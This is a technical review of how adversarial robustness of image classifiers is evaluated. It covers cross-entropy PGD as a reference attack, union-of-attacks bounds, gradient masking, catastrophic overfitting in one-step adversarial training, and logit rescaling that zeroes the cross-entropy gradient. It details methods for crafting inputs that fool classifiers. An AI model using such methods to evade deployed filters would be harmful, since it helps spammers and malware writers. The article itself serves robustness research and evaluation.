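# The cross-entropy attack as a reference for robustness tests, and the limits of trusting one attack

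## What an attack can and cannot prove

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake. An adversarial attack is the procedure that searches for the alteration. Attacks matter for security because spammers and malware writers benefit when a filter misclassifies their inputs. Researchers also use attacks to learn how a model behaves at its worst, which a test on ordinary inputs cannot show. They usually attack each image in a set and count how many the model still classifies correctly.

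That count depends on the attack as much as on the model. Evaluators therefore often pick one strong or compute-heavy attack and treat its results as the truth when they judge attacks that use less compute. This reference attack serves as an oracle, and for years the most common choice was an attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. How far to trust it depends on what an attack can prove.

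### Classifiers, losses and allowed changes

A classifier takes an input x, here an image stored as pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one score z_k for each class k. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. If the correct class is y and the model gives it probability p_y, the cross-entropy loss is L = −log p_y, which is near zero when p_y is near one and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Training changes the model's weights to lower this loss, while a cross-entropy attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

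Suppose three classes have logits 4, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct. Its probability is 0.84 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.17. If an attacker alters the image until the logits are 2.5, 2.7 and 1, the model errs and the loss is 0.89. Logits of 2, 1.8 and 1.8 give a higher loss, 0.97, but the model is still right. With K classes, a loss below log 2 guarantees a correct answer and a loss above log K guarantees a wrong one. Between these values, the answer can be right or wrong. The margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, is positive exactly when the model errs. In the three cases above, it equals −2, 0.2 and −0.2.

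An attacker who may change anything can always win, for instance by replacing the image with a picture of something else. A test therefore needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes it this way. Research on images mostly limits the attacker's capabilities by bounding the size of the change, measured with a norm. Under the ℓ∞ bound, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. A common ε for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 bound instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can at most query the model.

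### Projected gradient descent

The standard cross-entropy attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train them. For the ℓ∞ bound, one update is

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)) )

and a full run goes as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image x, or from x itself.
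2. Run the model on the current image x_t and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, how fast the loss would rise if each pixel grew brighter.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry. Move the pixel up by the step size α where the sign is positive and down by α where it is negative.
4. Apply the projection Π: put any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back at the edge of its range, and do the same for any value below 0 or above 1.
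5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, check whether the model now errs, and if it does not, perhaps restart from another random point.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at its original value and whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the edge of its range in four steps, and the projection then holds it there. (The attack climbs the loss; the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss.)

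Using only the gradient's sign fits the bound. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, moving every pixel the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign would raise the loss the most, however small that gradient was. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes this one jump. Real networks are not linear, so PGD takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

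### One-sided evidence

Those tests all used the same network and differed only in the search, so the drop from 56.1% to 45.8% measures how many vulnerable images the weaker searches missed. The twenty-step search may have missed some too.

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly and that no allowed change can make it misclassify. If an attack finds an altered image inside the bound that the model misclassifies, the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once. If the attack finds nothing, a different attack might still succeed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) state in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one way past a defense is enough to refute it, whereas its designer has to show that no attack can work. The same holds for attacks that paraphrase text. *Generalised Eigenvalue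 Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats a successful paraphrase as a witness of vulnerability, and recommends that researchers publish a failed attack together with the search that produced it.

The upper bound follows in two lines. Let r(x) be 1 if image x is truly robust and 0 otherwise, and let s(x) be 1 if the model survives a given attack on x. A truly robust image survives every attack, so r(x) ≤ s(x) for each image, and averaging over the test set gives

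true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under the attack.

This argument holds however weak the attack is. Even an attack that does nothing yields a valid upper bound, the clean accuracy. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, write the same relation in terms of loss. They call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss an attack reaches the model's "obscurity" to that attack. They contrast this with ordinary testing, where the average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. An attack can underestimate the worst-case loss but never overestimate it, and a larger test set does not shrink the error. The error can be very large. A denoising defense for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, kept 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation, but 0% under an attack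 that estimates slopes from pairs of model outputs instead of using the model's own gradients.

Sometimes the threat model alone shows that a failed attack is uninformative. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform gray, which no classifier can label, so the 70% could only mean that the attack missed adversarial images within its limit.

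An attack proves that a model can be fooled on an input when the altered image stays within the bound, the bound is small enough that the correct label stays the same, and the model under test misclassifies the image. An attacker who works on a stand-in model must therefore run the result on the real one, and if the model has random components, the error should recur over fresh runs. Only a proof can establish that the model classifies every altered image within the bound correctly. The share of inputs with such a proof, called the certified accuracy, is never higher than the true robust accuracy.

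### Two attacks on the same images

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images correctly. An attack that uses little compute makes the model misclassify 300 of them, and an attack that uses more compute makes it misclassify 500, with 260 images in both groups. Each image falls into one of four cases.

| Cheap attack | Expensive attack | Images | What one may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | 260 | The image is vulnerable. |
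| fails | succeeds | 240 | The image is vulnerable, and the cheap attack missed it. |
| succeeds | fails | 40 | The image is vulnerable, and the expensive attack missed it. |
| fails | fails | 460 | Unknown. The image may be robust, or both attacks may have missed an error. |

On its own, the attack that uses less compute gives a robust accuracy of 70%, and the one that uses more gives 50%. But together they break 260 + 240 + 40 = 540 images, so the true value cannot exceed 46%. Under this union rule, or per-input worst case, an image counts as robust only if it survives every attack in the test. Goodfellow (2018) calls the rule attack bundling in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library for such tests. Carlini and colleagues also recommend it, and in their notation the evaluator takes the minimum over attacks for each image, then the mean over images.

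The 40 images in the third row lower the score by four points, and they also show that the expensive attack's failures don't prove robustness. If an evaluator labels all 500 images that survived the expensive attack as robust, at least 40 of those labels, or 8%, are wrong. Worse, if the evaluator grades the cheap attack against these labels, its 40 extra successes will count as false alarms, and only 87% of its 300 successes will appear real when all of them are. The second row doesn't have this problem, because the expensive attack produced altered images that the model misclassifies. The evaluator can fairly count those 240 images as misses by the cheap attack. A reference attack is therefore reliable for finding another attack's misses but not for rejecting its successes.

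The overlap between the two attacks gives a reliable estimate of how many vulnerable images remain among the 460 only if the attacks succeed independently of each other. Under that assumption, the method ecologists use to estimate a fish population from two catches gives a total of 300 × 500 / 260, or about 577 vulnerable images, of which 37 would still be undiscovered. However, attacks that follow the same gradient tend to fail on the same images, and the estimate is then too low by an unknown amount.

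Taking the union of several attacks can raise the measured error rate a lot or very little. Goodfellow gives an extreme case with n images and n attacks, each of which fools the model on a different single image. Each attack alone has an error rate of 1/n, which is close to zero for large n, while the union has an error rate of 100%. The difference is usually smaller in practice. When Goodfellow combined a 40-step PGD, a 1,000-step PGD and random noise against a digit classifier, the combination was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone. Carlini and colleagues also remark that the single most effective attack often comes very close to the union. This is probably why people still trust one strong attack, which tends to give nearly the right error rate unless it breaks down on the model being tested.

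### Why evaluators still appoint a reference

One reason is computing time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into features for a simple classifier, under an ℓ2 bound. PGD with 10 steps took 2.15 GPU-hours for the whole pool, and PGD with 200 steps, which they used as the reference, took 41.03. The longer run lowered ViT-B/16's score from 60.1% to 8.4%, but DINO ViT-S/16's by only 2.0 points. It was useful because the 10-step scores had almost no correlation with how far each encoder's score would fall (a rank correlation of −0.006).

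The 200-step attack still missed some vulnerable images. Huang and colleagues ran it for 500 steps on five encoders and examined images where a single gradient step had done much less than the gradient predicted and later steps had made up the shortfall. Of the images in this group that had survived 200 steps, 27.9% failed by step 500. Using more computation does not always make an attack stronger, either. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that a fixed-step PGD that detects when it has begun to cycle often left fewer survivors than APGD, a more elaborate variant that adapts its step size, and used less computation. The paper recommends running the faster attack first, because an image it fools needs no further testing. Under the union rule, this saves computation without changing the result.

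Evaluators also need to compare models. If one team tests defense A with attack X and another tests defense B with attack Y, the two scores do not show which defense is stronger. Using a common attack at least puts every model through the same test. But Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high score on a fixed test may reflect a strong defense or a weak attack, and that the test offers no way to tell which. Even the same attack can perform differently from one implementation to another. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how closely they approached the best result of all the attacks they had run. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another.

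Measuring what fraction of vulnerable images a low-compute attack catches, or testing whether a warning sign predicts vulnerability, requires a label for every input or model showing whether it is vulnerable. No such labels exist for most networks, so evaluators use the strongest attack they have to supply them. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) openly treats AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as the closest thing then available to a true measure of robustness.

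Cross-entropy PGD had a good claim to the role before AutoAttack. Cross-entropy is the loss that classifiers already train on, so the attack needs no new machinery, and each step costs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Mądry and colleagues also built their defense around it. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

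and PGD is the tool for the inner maximum. To see whether the tool was adequate, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher ones. They granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. Their evidence also concerned the height of the loss, which, as the three-class example shows, is not quite the same thing as an error.

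Cross-entropy worked well as the attack loss on adversarially trained models. On the CIFAR-10 network, a margin-type loss did no better, leaving 46.8% accuracy after thirty steps, compared with 45.8% after twenty steps with cross-entropy. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 conference, and adversarial training was one of only two that did not depend on degrading the attacker's gradients. Gomes later measured similar accuracy for a PGD-trained network under PGD (29.5%) and AutoAttack (27.5%). But in the same tests, a network whose training had only clipped the size of the gradients kept 11.5% accuracy under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack, so every image that withstood PGD was still vulnerable.

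### Gradient masking and weak attacks

Two different faults can produce a result like that. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) separates failures of the loss landscape, which come from the model and the choice of loss, from failures of the optimization, which come from how someone ran the attack.

Gradient masking is a property of a model's loss landscape in which the gradients are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which gives the example of replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbor classifier, whose output changes only in jumps and so provides no gradient to follow. A gradient can also be too small, too noisy or misdirected, and according to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), the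 defender may cause this unintentionally. Gomes pictures an image as a point, with an arrow for the gradient and a line where the model's answer changes. Masking turns the arrow without moving the line, whereas real robustness moves the line further from the point.

Gradient masking was common among early defenses. Seven of the nine that Athalye and colleagues examined relied on it, using operations without a derivative, randomness, or computations so deep that the gradient exploded or vanished. Attacks designed to get around the masking broke six of the seven completely and one in part. They used expectation over transformation (EoT) against randomized defenses, averaging the gradient over many random runs to find a usable direction. Masking also occurs in undefended networks, since the cross-entropy gradient can vanish when a network assigns very high probability to its answer.

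An attack can also be weak when the gradients are informative but the attacker uses them badly, usually by taking too few steps or choosing a poor step size. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, compared a network trained with excessive weight decay, a penalty on large weights, with one trained without regularization. After five steps of PGD, the first kept 7.11% accuracy and the second 0.12%, which looks like a benefit of weight decay. After 100 steps, the first was also below 0.1%. The number of steps needed can vary between images too. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), an ordinary network failed at the first update of a 20-step attack, whereas a moderately robust one failed on different images throughout the run, so a shorter run would have labeled the later failures robust. Pintor and colleagues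 found that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image of the run even when an earlier one had already fooled the model, so it discarded successful attacks.

A weak attack and masked gradients call for different remedies. More steps, a better step size or a few restarts will fix a weak attack, and Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds on more images. If it doesn't, it has probably converged, but the remaining images may still not be robust, because an attack on masked gradients can also stop improving. Detecting masking requires an attack that uses a different loss, a substitute model, or only the target's outputs. If an attack without gradients fools the model where a well-run PGD fails (the third row of the table), Carlini and colleagues regard that as strong evidence of masking. The two faults can be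 hard to tell apart. Carlini and colleagues mention cases in which gradient descent succeeded only after a million steps, and the earlier failures could be attributed either to masked gradients or to stopping too soon. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model without the usual warning signs may still have masked gradients, because those signs do not cover every case.

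## One-step training: a case where the stronger attack settles the question

Adversarial training attacks every batch of images before updating the weights, and the attack accounts for most of the computation. The one-step attack FGSM reduces this computation because its single step, δ = ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y)), needs only one gradient. Training on FGSM images takes two forward and backward passes through the network per batch, one to alter the images and one to update the weights, while training on seven-step PGD images takes eight. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that one epoch (one pass through the training images) on CIFAR-10 took 25 seconds with the one-step attack and 105 seconds with seven-step PGD.

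The saving carries a risk. A network trained on FGSM images can become moderately robust and then, within an epoch or two, lose nearly all its accuracy under PGD while its accuracy under FGSM jumps. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. An evaluator who tested only with FGSM would think the network had improved.

### The collapse during training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked FGSM and PGD while an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. For about the first 22 epochs the attacks nearly agreed, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

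Here the network overfits to one attack, and its accuracy under PGD drops to zero even on the training images. An overfitted model usually does well on those images and badly only on new ones. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the failure, and the same training recipe doesn't always produce it. Gomes trained two networks on FGSM images with ε = 8/255. One had 33.5% accuracy under FGSM and 27.5% under PGD, while the other had 73% under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

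### Why one large step misses the errors

FGSM finds the worst allowed change if the loss is linear inside the bound. But training on FGSM images lowers the loss only at the end of FGSM's single step. A network can therefore learn a curved loss surface, where the loss is low at the end of the step but high somewhere along it.

A second-order approximation makes this concrete. Write g for the gradient, p for its sign and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. After a step of size α in the direction p, the loss is roughly

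L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + (α²/2) pᵀHp

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the surface bends downward, pᵀHp is negative, and the loss peaks at α* = ‖g‖₁ / |pᵀHp|. At 2α* it is back where it began. With a peak at 3/255, then, a jump of 8/255 lands where the loss is lower than on the original image, and a search in small steps would have met the peak on the way.

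Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attacked a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was 38.2% at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255. Real robustness cannot rise with the bound, because an attacker who may change pixels by 5/255 may also change them by 3/255. The FGSM scores are therefore inconsistent as measures of robustness, even without PGD, which left an accuracy of 0.2% at 3/255. Wong and colleagues also found that the changes PGD made to fool a collapsed network tended to lie inside the bound, whereas against a robust network they lay near the edge of the bound.

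To measure the bending directly, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment as

E[ cos( ∇_x L(x, y), ∇_x L(x + η, y) ) ]

where η is random noise of up to ε per pixel and the average runs over images and noise. The value is 1 if the loss is linear inside the bound and near 0 if the gradients at nearby points are almost perpendicular. In the run described above, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse.

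The same collapse also occurred in a network with a single layer of four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. The cause was easier to find in such a small network. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

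### PGD as an alarm

Wong and colleagues used PGD to catch the collapse during training. At the end of an epoch, they ran a five-step PGD from one starting point on a single batch of 128 training images. If accuracy on the batch suddenly dropped, they stopped and kept the network from before the drop. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 390 batches, so the check adds less than 1% to the computation.

Their learning curves plot the error rates under both attacks for a run that starts FGSM from the unaltered image. The error under PGD rises sharply while the network keeps fitting the FGSM images. The table gives final accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs. The FGSM runs lasted up to 30 epochs, with a learning rate that rose from zero to 0.2 and back. For the final test, Wong and colleagues used a much stronger PGD than in the alarm, with 50 steps of 2/255 and ten random restarts.

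| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with the alarm | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, with the alarm | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

A batch of 128 images is enough for this purpose. If the true accuracy under the attack is 40%, chance moves the score on such a batch by about four points either way, so a fall to zero is unmistakable. Stopping at the alarm lowers clean accuracy, by about 14 points in the first pair of rows, because training ends early. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead describes switching to PGD training when the collapse appears, which lets the network recover and training continue.

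### Repairs and their limits

Judging by the third row of the table, a random start might solve the problem. Wong and colleagues thought it helped because it made the training images more varied, with pixels changed by amounts between zero and ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every pixel change from a ten-step PGD to the full ε before training on the images. The network still reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety was not needed. They argue that a random start works because it makes the average change smaller, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as the random start (45.4% against 45.6%, both with early stopping).

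A shorter step only raises the ε at which training collapses. With a random start, training worked up to ε = 9/255 instead of 6/255, but at 10/255 the network again had 0% accuracy under PGD. Longer training can also bring the collapse back. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Two-step PGD training averaged 9.9% accuracy at ε = 16/255 with a standard deviation of 14 points, which suggests that it too collapsed in some runs but not in others.

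Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fix, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 16/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

### Which methods still collapse

By 2026 there were many more one-step methods, and Teymourian and colleagues compared eleven of them with their own, SORA. They kept each method's settings fixed and tested the resulting networks with FGSM, ten-step PGD and AutoAttack. A high FGSM score with a near-zero PGD score indicated a collapse.

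On CIFAR-10 with a common 18-layer network, only plain FGSM training collapsed. On a wider network, accuracy under PGD fell to 0.06% for FGSM with a random start and 0.01% for ZeroGrad, which leaves pixels with small gradients unchanged. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, FGSM with a random start failed completely on three of four networks. Far more methods failed on PathMNIST, a dataset of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. These are some of the PathMNIST results for the 18-layer network at ε = 8/255.

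| Training method | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 80.8% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| FGSM with a random start | 87.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| ZeroGrad | 73.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| GradAlign | 38.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| ATAS (step size adapted to each image) | 71.5% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| N-FGSM (larger random start, no clipping to ε) | 55.4% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| ELLE (penalty on nonlinearity) | 50.2% | 40.5% | 34.6% |
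| SORA | 55.6% | 43.6% | 35.5% |
| Two-step PGD | 55.3% | 47.5% | 40.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 57.6% | 54.5% | 50.7% |

SORA estimates the peak α* from gradients on earlier batches and shortens its step when the surface curves. It then picks each pixel's step size at random, up to twice ε when the surface is nearly linear.

The comparison somewhat favors SORA, because Teymourian and colleagues chose two of its settings using PathMNIST, while the other methods ran with settings their designers had mostly chosen on other images. When the team tried other settings for the rivals, ELLE roughly matched SORA on PathMNIST, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped. GradAlign and ZeroGrad still did badly, reaching at most 8.7% and 16.4% respectively under PGD. Two-step PGD training also beat SORA on these images, using three passes per batch instead of two, so a one-step method may not be the best trade-off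 here.

Teymourian and colleagues also looked for an earlier warning of the collapse than PGD gives. Their signal, PertAlign, is the cosine between the gradient that training uses to alter an image and the gradient at the altered image. Training already computes nearly all of this, so the signal requires almost no extra computation. In a CIFAR-10 run with plain FGSM, PertAlign and gradient alignment began to fall around batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged around batch 3,825. This comparison uses PGD to date the collapse. A stronger attack might have detected it earlier, which would shorten PertAlign's lead of 50 batches.

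### Why PGD's verdict holds, and where it stops

FGSM and PGD raise the same loss on the same network under the same bound, and PGD differs only in computing more gradients, so the gap between their scores cannot come from a more generous threat model. The evidence for a collapse is PGD's successes, which set an upper bound on robust accuracy. When that bound is zero, the true robust accuracy on those images must be zero too. Gomes also attacked the collapsed network with SPSA, a black-box attack, which left only 2% accuracy.

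None of this shows that a model which withstands PGD is robust. The 38.86% that Wong and colleagues recovered with their alarm counts images on which PGD failed, and some of those may still be vulnerable. The overestimate can be small. For a digit classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained with FGSM from a random start, accuracy at ε = 0.1 was 97.5% under PGD and 96.8% by an exact calculation. The gap was larger for GradAlign at ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 28.9% under PGD and 20.6% under AutoAttack. In the PathMNIST table, AutoAttack reduced N-FGSM's accuracy to 1.9%, although its 18.8% under PGD looks like weak but genuine robustness.

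A high score under PGD can be just as misleading. Gomes tested two published defenses, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, which kept 73.5% and 67.5% accuracy under a 25-step PGD attack. SPSA gave almost the same scores, 73% and 67%, so the check that confirmed the collapse would also have seemed to confirm these defenses. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both to 39%.

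## Rescaled outputs: the same classifier with a different cross-entropy verdict

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest, so the classifier gives the same answer on every image. Its adversarial examples and true robust accuracy also stay the same. But the cross-entropy loss depends on how large the logits are, so a cross-entropy attack can fool the classifier on half of the images at one scale and on almost none at another. The robust accuracies measured at the two scales are both upper bounds on the true value, so the lower one is the better estimate.

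### Why the gradient vanishes

Putting the softmax formula into L = −log p_y gives

L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The attack needs the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels. The first term contributes −∇z_y. The logarithm contributes Σ_j exp(z_j)∇z_j divided by Σ_j exp(z_j), which is Σ_j p_j∇z_j. Collecting the two terms that contain the correct class y leaves

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i∇z_i

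The first term pushes the correct class's logit down, and the others push the wrong classes' logits up, each in proportion to its probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, 1 − p_y equals the sum of the wrong-class probabilities, and the gradient can also be written as

∇L = Σ_(i≠y) p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

Every term now contains a wrong-class probability p_i. When the correct-class probability p_y is close to 1, every p_i is close to 0, and so is the gradient.

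With exact arithmetic, this would be harmless under the ℓ∞ bound, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, however small the entry is. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough number becomes exactly zero.

### Three sets of logits in 32-bit arithmetic

Networks typically run in 32-bit arithmetic, which has no positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵. Suppose that a model gives the correct class a logit of 200 and two wrong classes a logit of 0. Relative to the correct class, each wrong class has a weight of exp(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷. This underflows to zero, so the computed probabilities are 1, 0 and 0, and the gradient is

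(1 − 1)∇z_y + 0·∇z_2 + 0·∇z_3 = 0

for every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, and PGD stays where it started. Taking more steps or larger ones makes no difference, and a restart only tries another random point.

Dividing the logits by 100 turns them into (2, 0, 0) without changing the model's answer. The probabilities are now about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the gradient is roughly −0.21∇z_y + 0.11∇z_2 + 0.11∇z_3, which the attack can use.

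Logits of (20, 0, 0) produce a less obvious error. Each wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The correct class's probability falls short of 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁹, but the 32-bit numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so it rounds to 1. The correct-class term then disappears from the gradient while the other two remain, and the attack raises the wrong logits even if the correct one rises faster. If brightening a pixel raises each wrong logit at a rate of 1 and the correct logit at a rate of 3, the exact gradient is proportional to 1 + 1 − 2·3 = −4, so the attack should darken the pixel. The rounded gradient is proportional to +2, so the attack brightens it and increases the correct class's lead.

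Higher precision raises the scale at which the gradient vanishes but does not prevent it from vanishing. In 64-bit arithmetic, the wrong-class probabilities for (200, 0, 0) stay nonzero, but p_y still rounds to 1. In 16-bit arithmetic, a lead of about 17 makes the whole gradient zero. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, noted that the cross-entropy gradient becomes exactly zero at a finite scale and that PGD then gets stuck.

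### Losses that avoid the problem

The margin loss, max_(i≠y) z_i − z_y, is computed directly from the logits. Its gradient is ∇z_j − ∇z_y, where j is the wrong class with the highest logit. The gradient contains no probabilities, so it doesn't vanish when the model is confident. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies the gradient by 100 and doesn't change its sign. Many papers call the margin loss the CW loss, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who used it in 2016 against a defense described below.

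The value of the margin loss still depends on the scale, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient as well. They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by another difference between logits:

DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

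Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest logits. Any factor common to all the logits cancels. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the classification is correct and is positive only when it is wrong. The table shows all three losses for the logits (4, 2, 1), with the first class correct, and for three altered versions that lead to the same decision.

| Change | Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
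|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2, 1) | 0.17 | −2 | −0.67 |
| Add 10 | (14, 12, 11) | 0.17 | −2 | −0.67 |
| Multiply by 100 | (400, 200, 100) | 0 after rounding | −200 | −0.67 |
| Divide by 100 | (0.04, 0.02, 0.01) | 1.08 | −0.02 | −0.67 |

Adding a constant affects none of the losses, whereas rescaling affects all but DLR. A targeted version of DLR aims at one chosen wrong class t:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

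Croce and Hein run it once for each of nine target classes, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class.

Even without rounding, scaling the logits changes how much weight cross-entropy gives each wrong class. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) describes the margin loss as a special case of cross-entropy with the logits divided by a very small number. This follows from the second form of the gradient above. As the logits grow, the runner-up's probability becomes much larger than those of the other wrong classes, and the direction of the gradient approaches ∇z_j − ∇z_y. With unlimited precision, cross-entropy on a network with hugely scaled-up logits would therefore be as good as the margin loss. Dividing the logits by a very large number instead gives all the wrong classes equal weight, so the attack pushes toward all of them at once.

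### The rescaling experiment

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon, Haim and colleagues, 2019). Its training method shapes the network's level sets, the surfaces in the space of images on which an output stays constant. Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. At each scale, they ran 100 steps of cross-entropy PGD with ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images and counted the gradient entries that were exactly zero. At the original scale, almost all the entries were zero, and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much lower and more accurate estimate of robustness.

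On the full test set, the network's clean accuracy was 81.30%. Croce and Hein measured 79.67% under APGD, their step-adapting attack, with the cross-entropy loss, and 41.16% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. So at least 48% of the images that survived the cross-entropy attack were vulnerable to the DLR attack. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 47.99%, which is another sign of gradient masking.

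A careful evaluator could have missed this if they had only checked whether the attack was too weak. Croce and Hein also ran cross-entropy attacks with five restarts, using PGD with three step sizes, the same three with momentum (which carries part of the previous step into the next), and APGD. Accuracy was 78.94% in all seven cases. Every version used the same useless gradient, so their agreement was not evidence that the attacks had converged. With the margin loss, the same PGD variants reduced accuracy to between 40.2% and 42.3%.

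While revising their paper, Atzmon and colleagues had themselves discovered that their networks resisted PGD with the cross-entropy loss but not with the margin loss. They attributed the difference to large gradients at the level set. Because they added the margin attack to their evaluation, their published accuracy of 43.17% was only about three points above the 40.22% that remained when Croce and Hein combined all their attacks.

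A later test separates the effect of scale from the effect of the loss more cleanly. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the same network with 100 steps of PGD and several losses, including two that rescale the logits and then apply ordinary cross-entropy. The simpler one divides the logits by the gap between the two highest, so (200, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0). It recomputes the gap at each step and treats it as a constant when taking the gradient.

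| Loss | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| DLR (untargeted) | 45.10% |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by the gap | 40.15% |
| Cross-entropy, scale chosen at each step | 40.12% |
| Margin | 40.07% |

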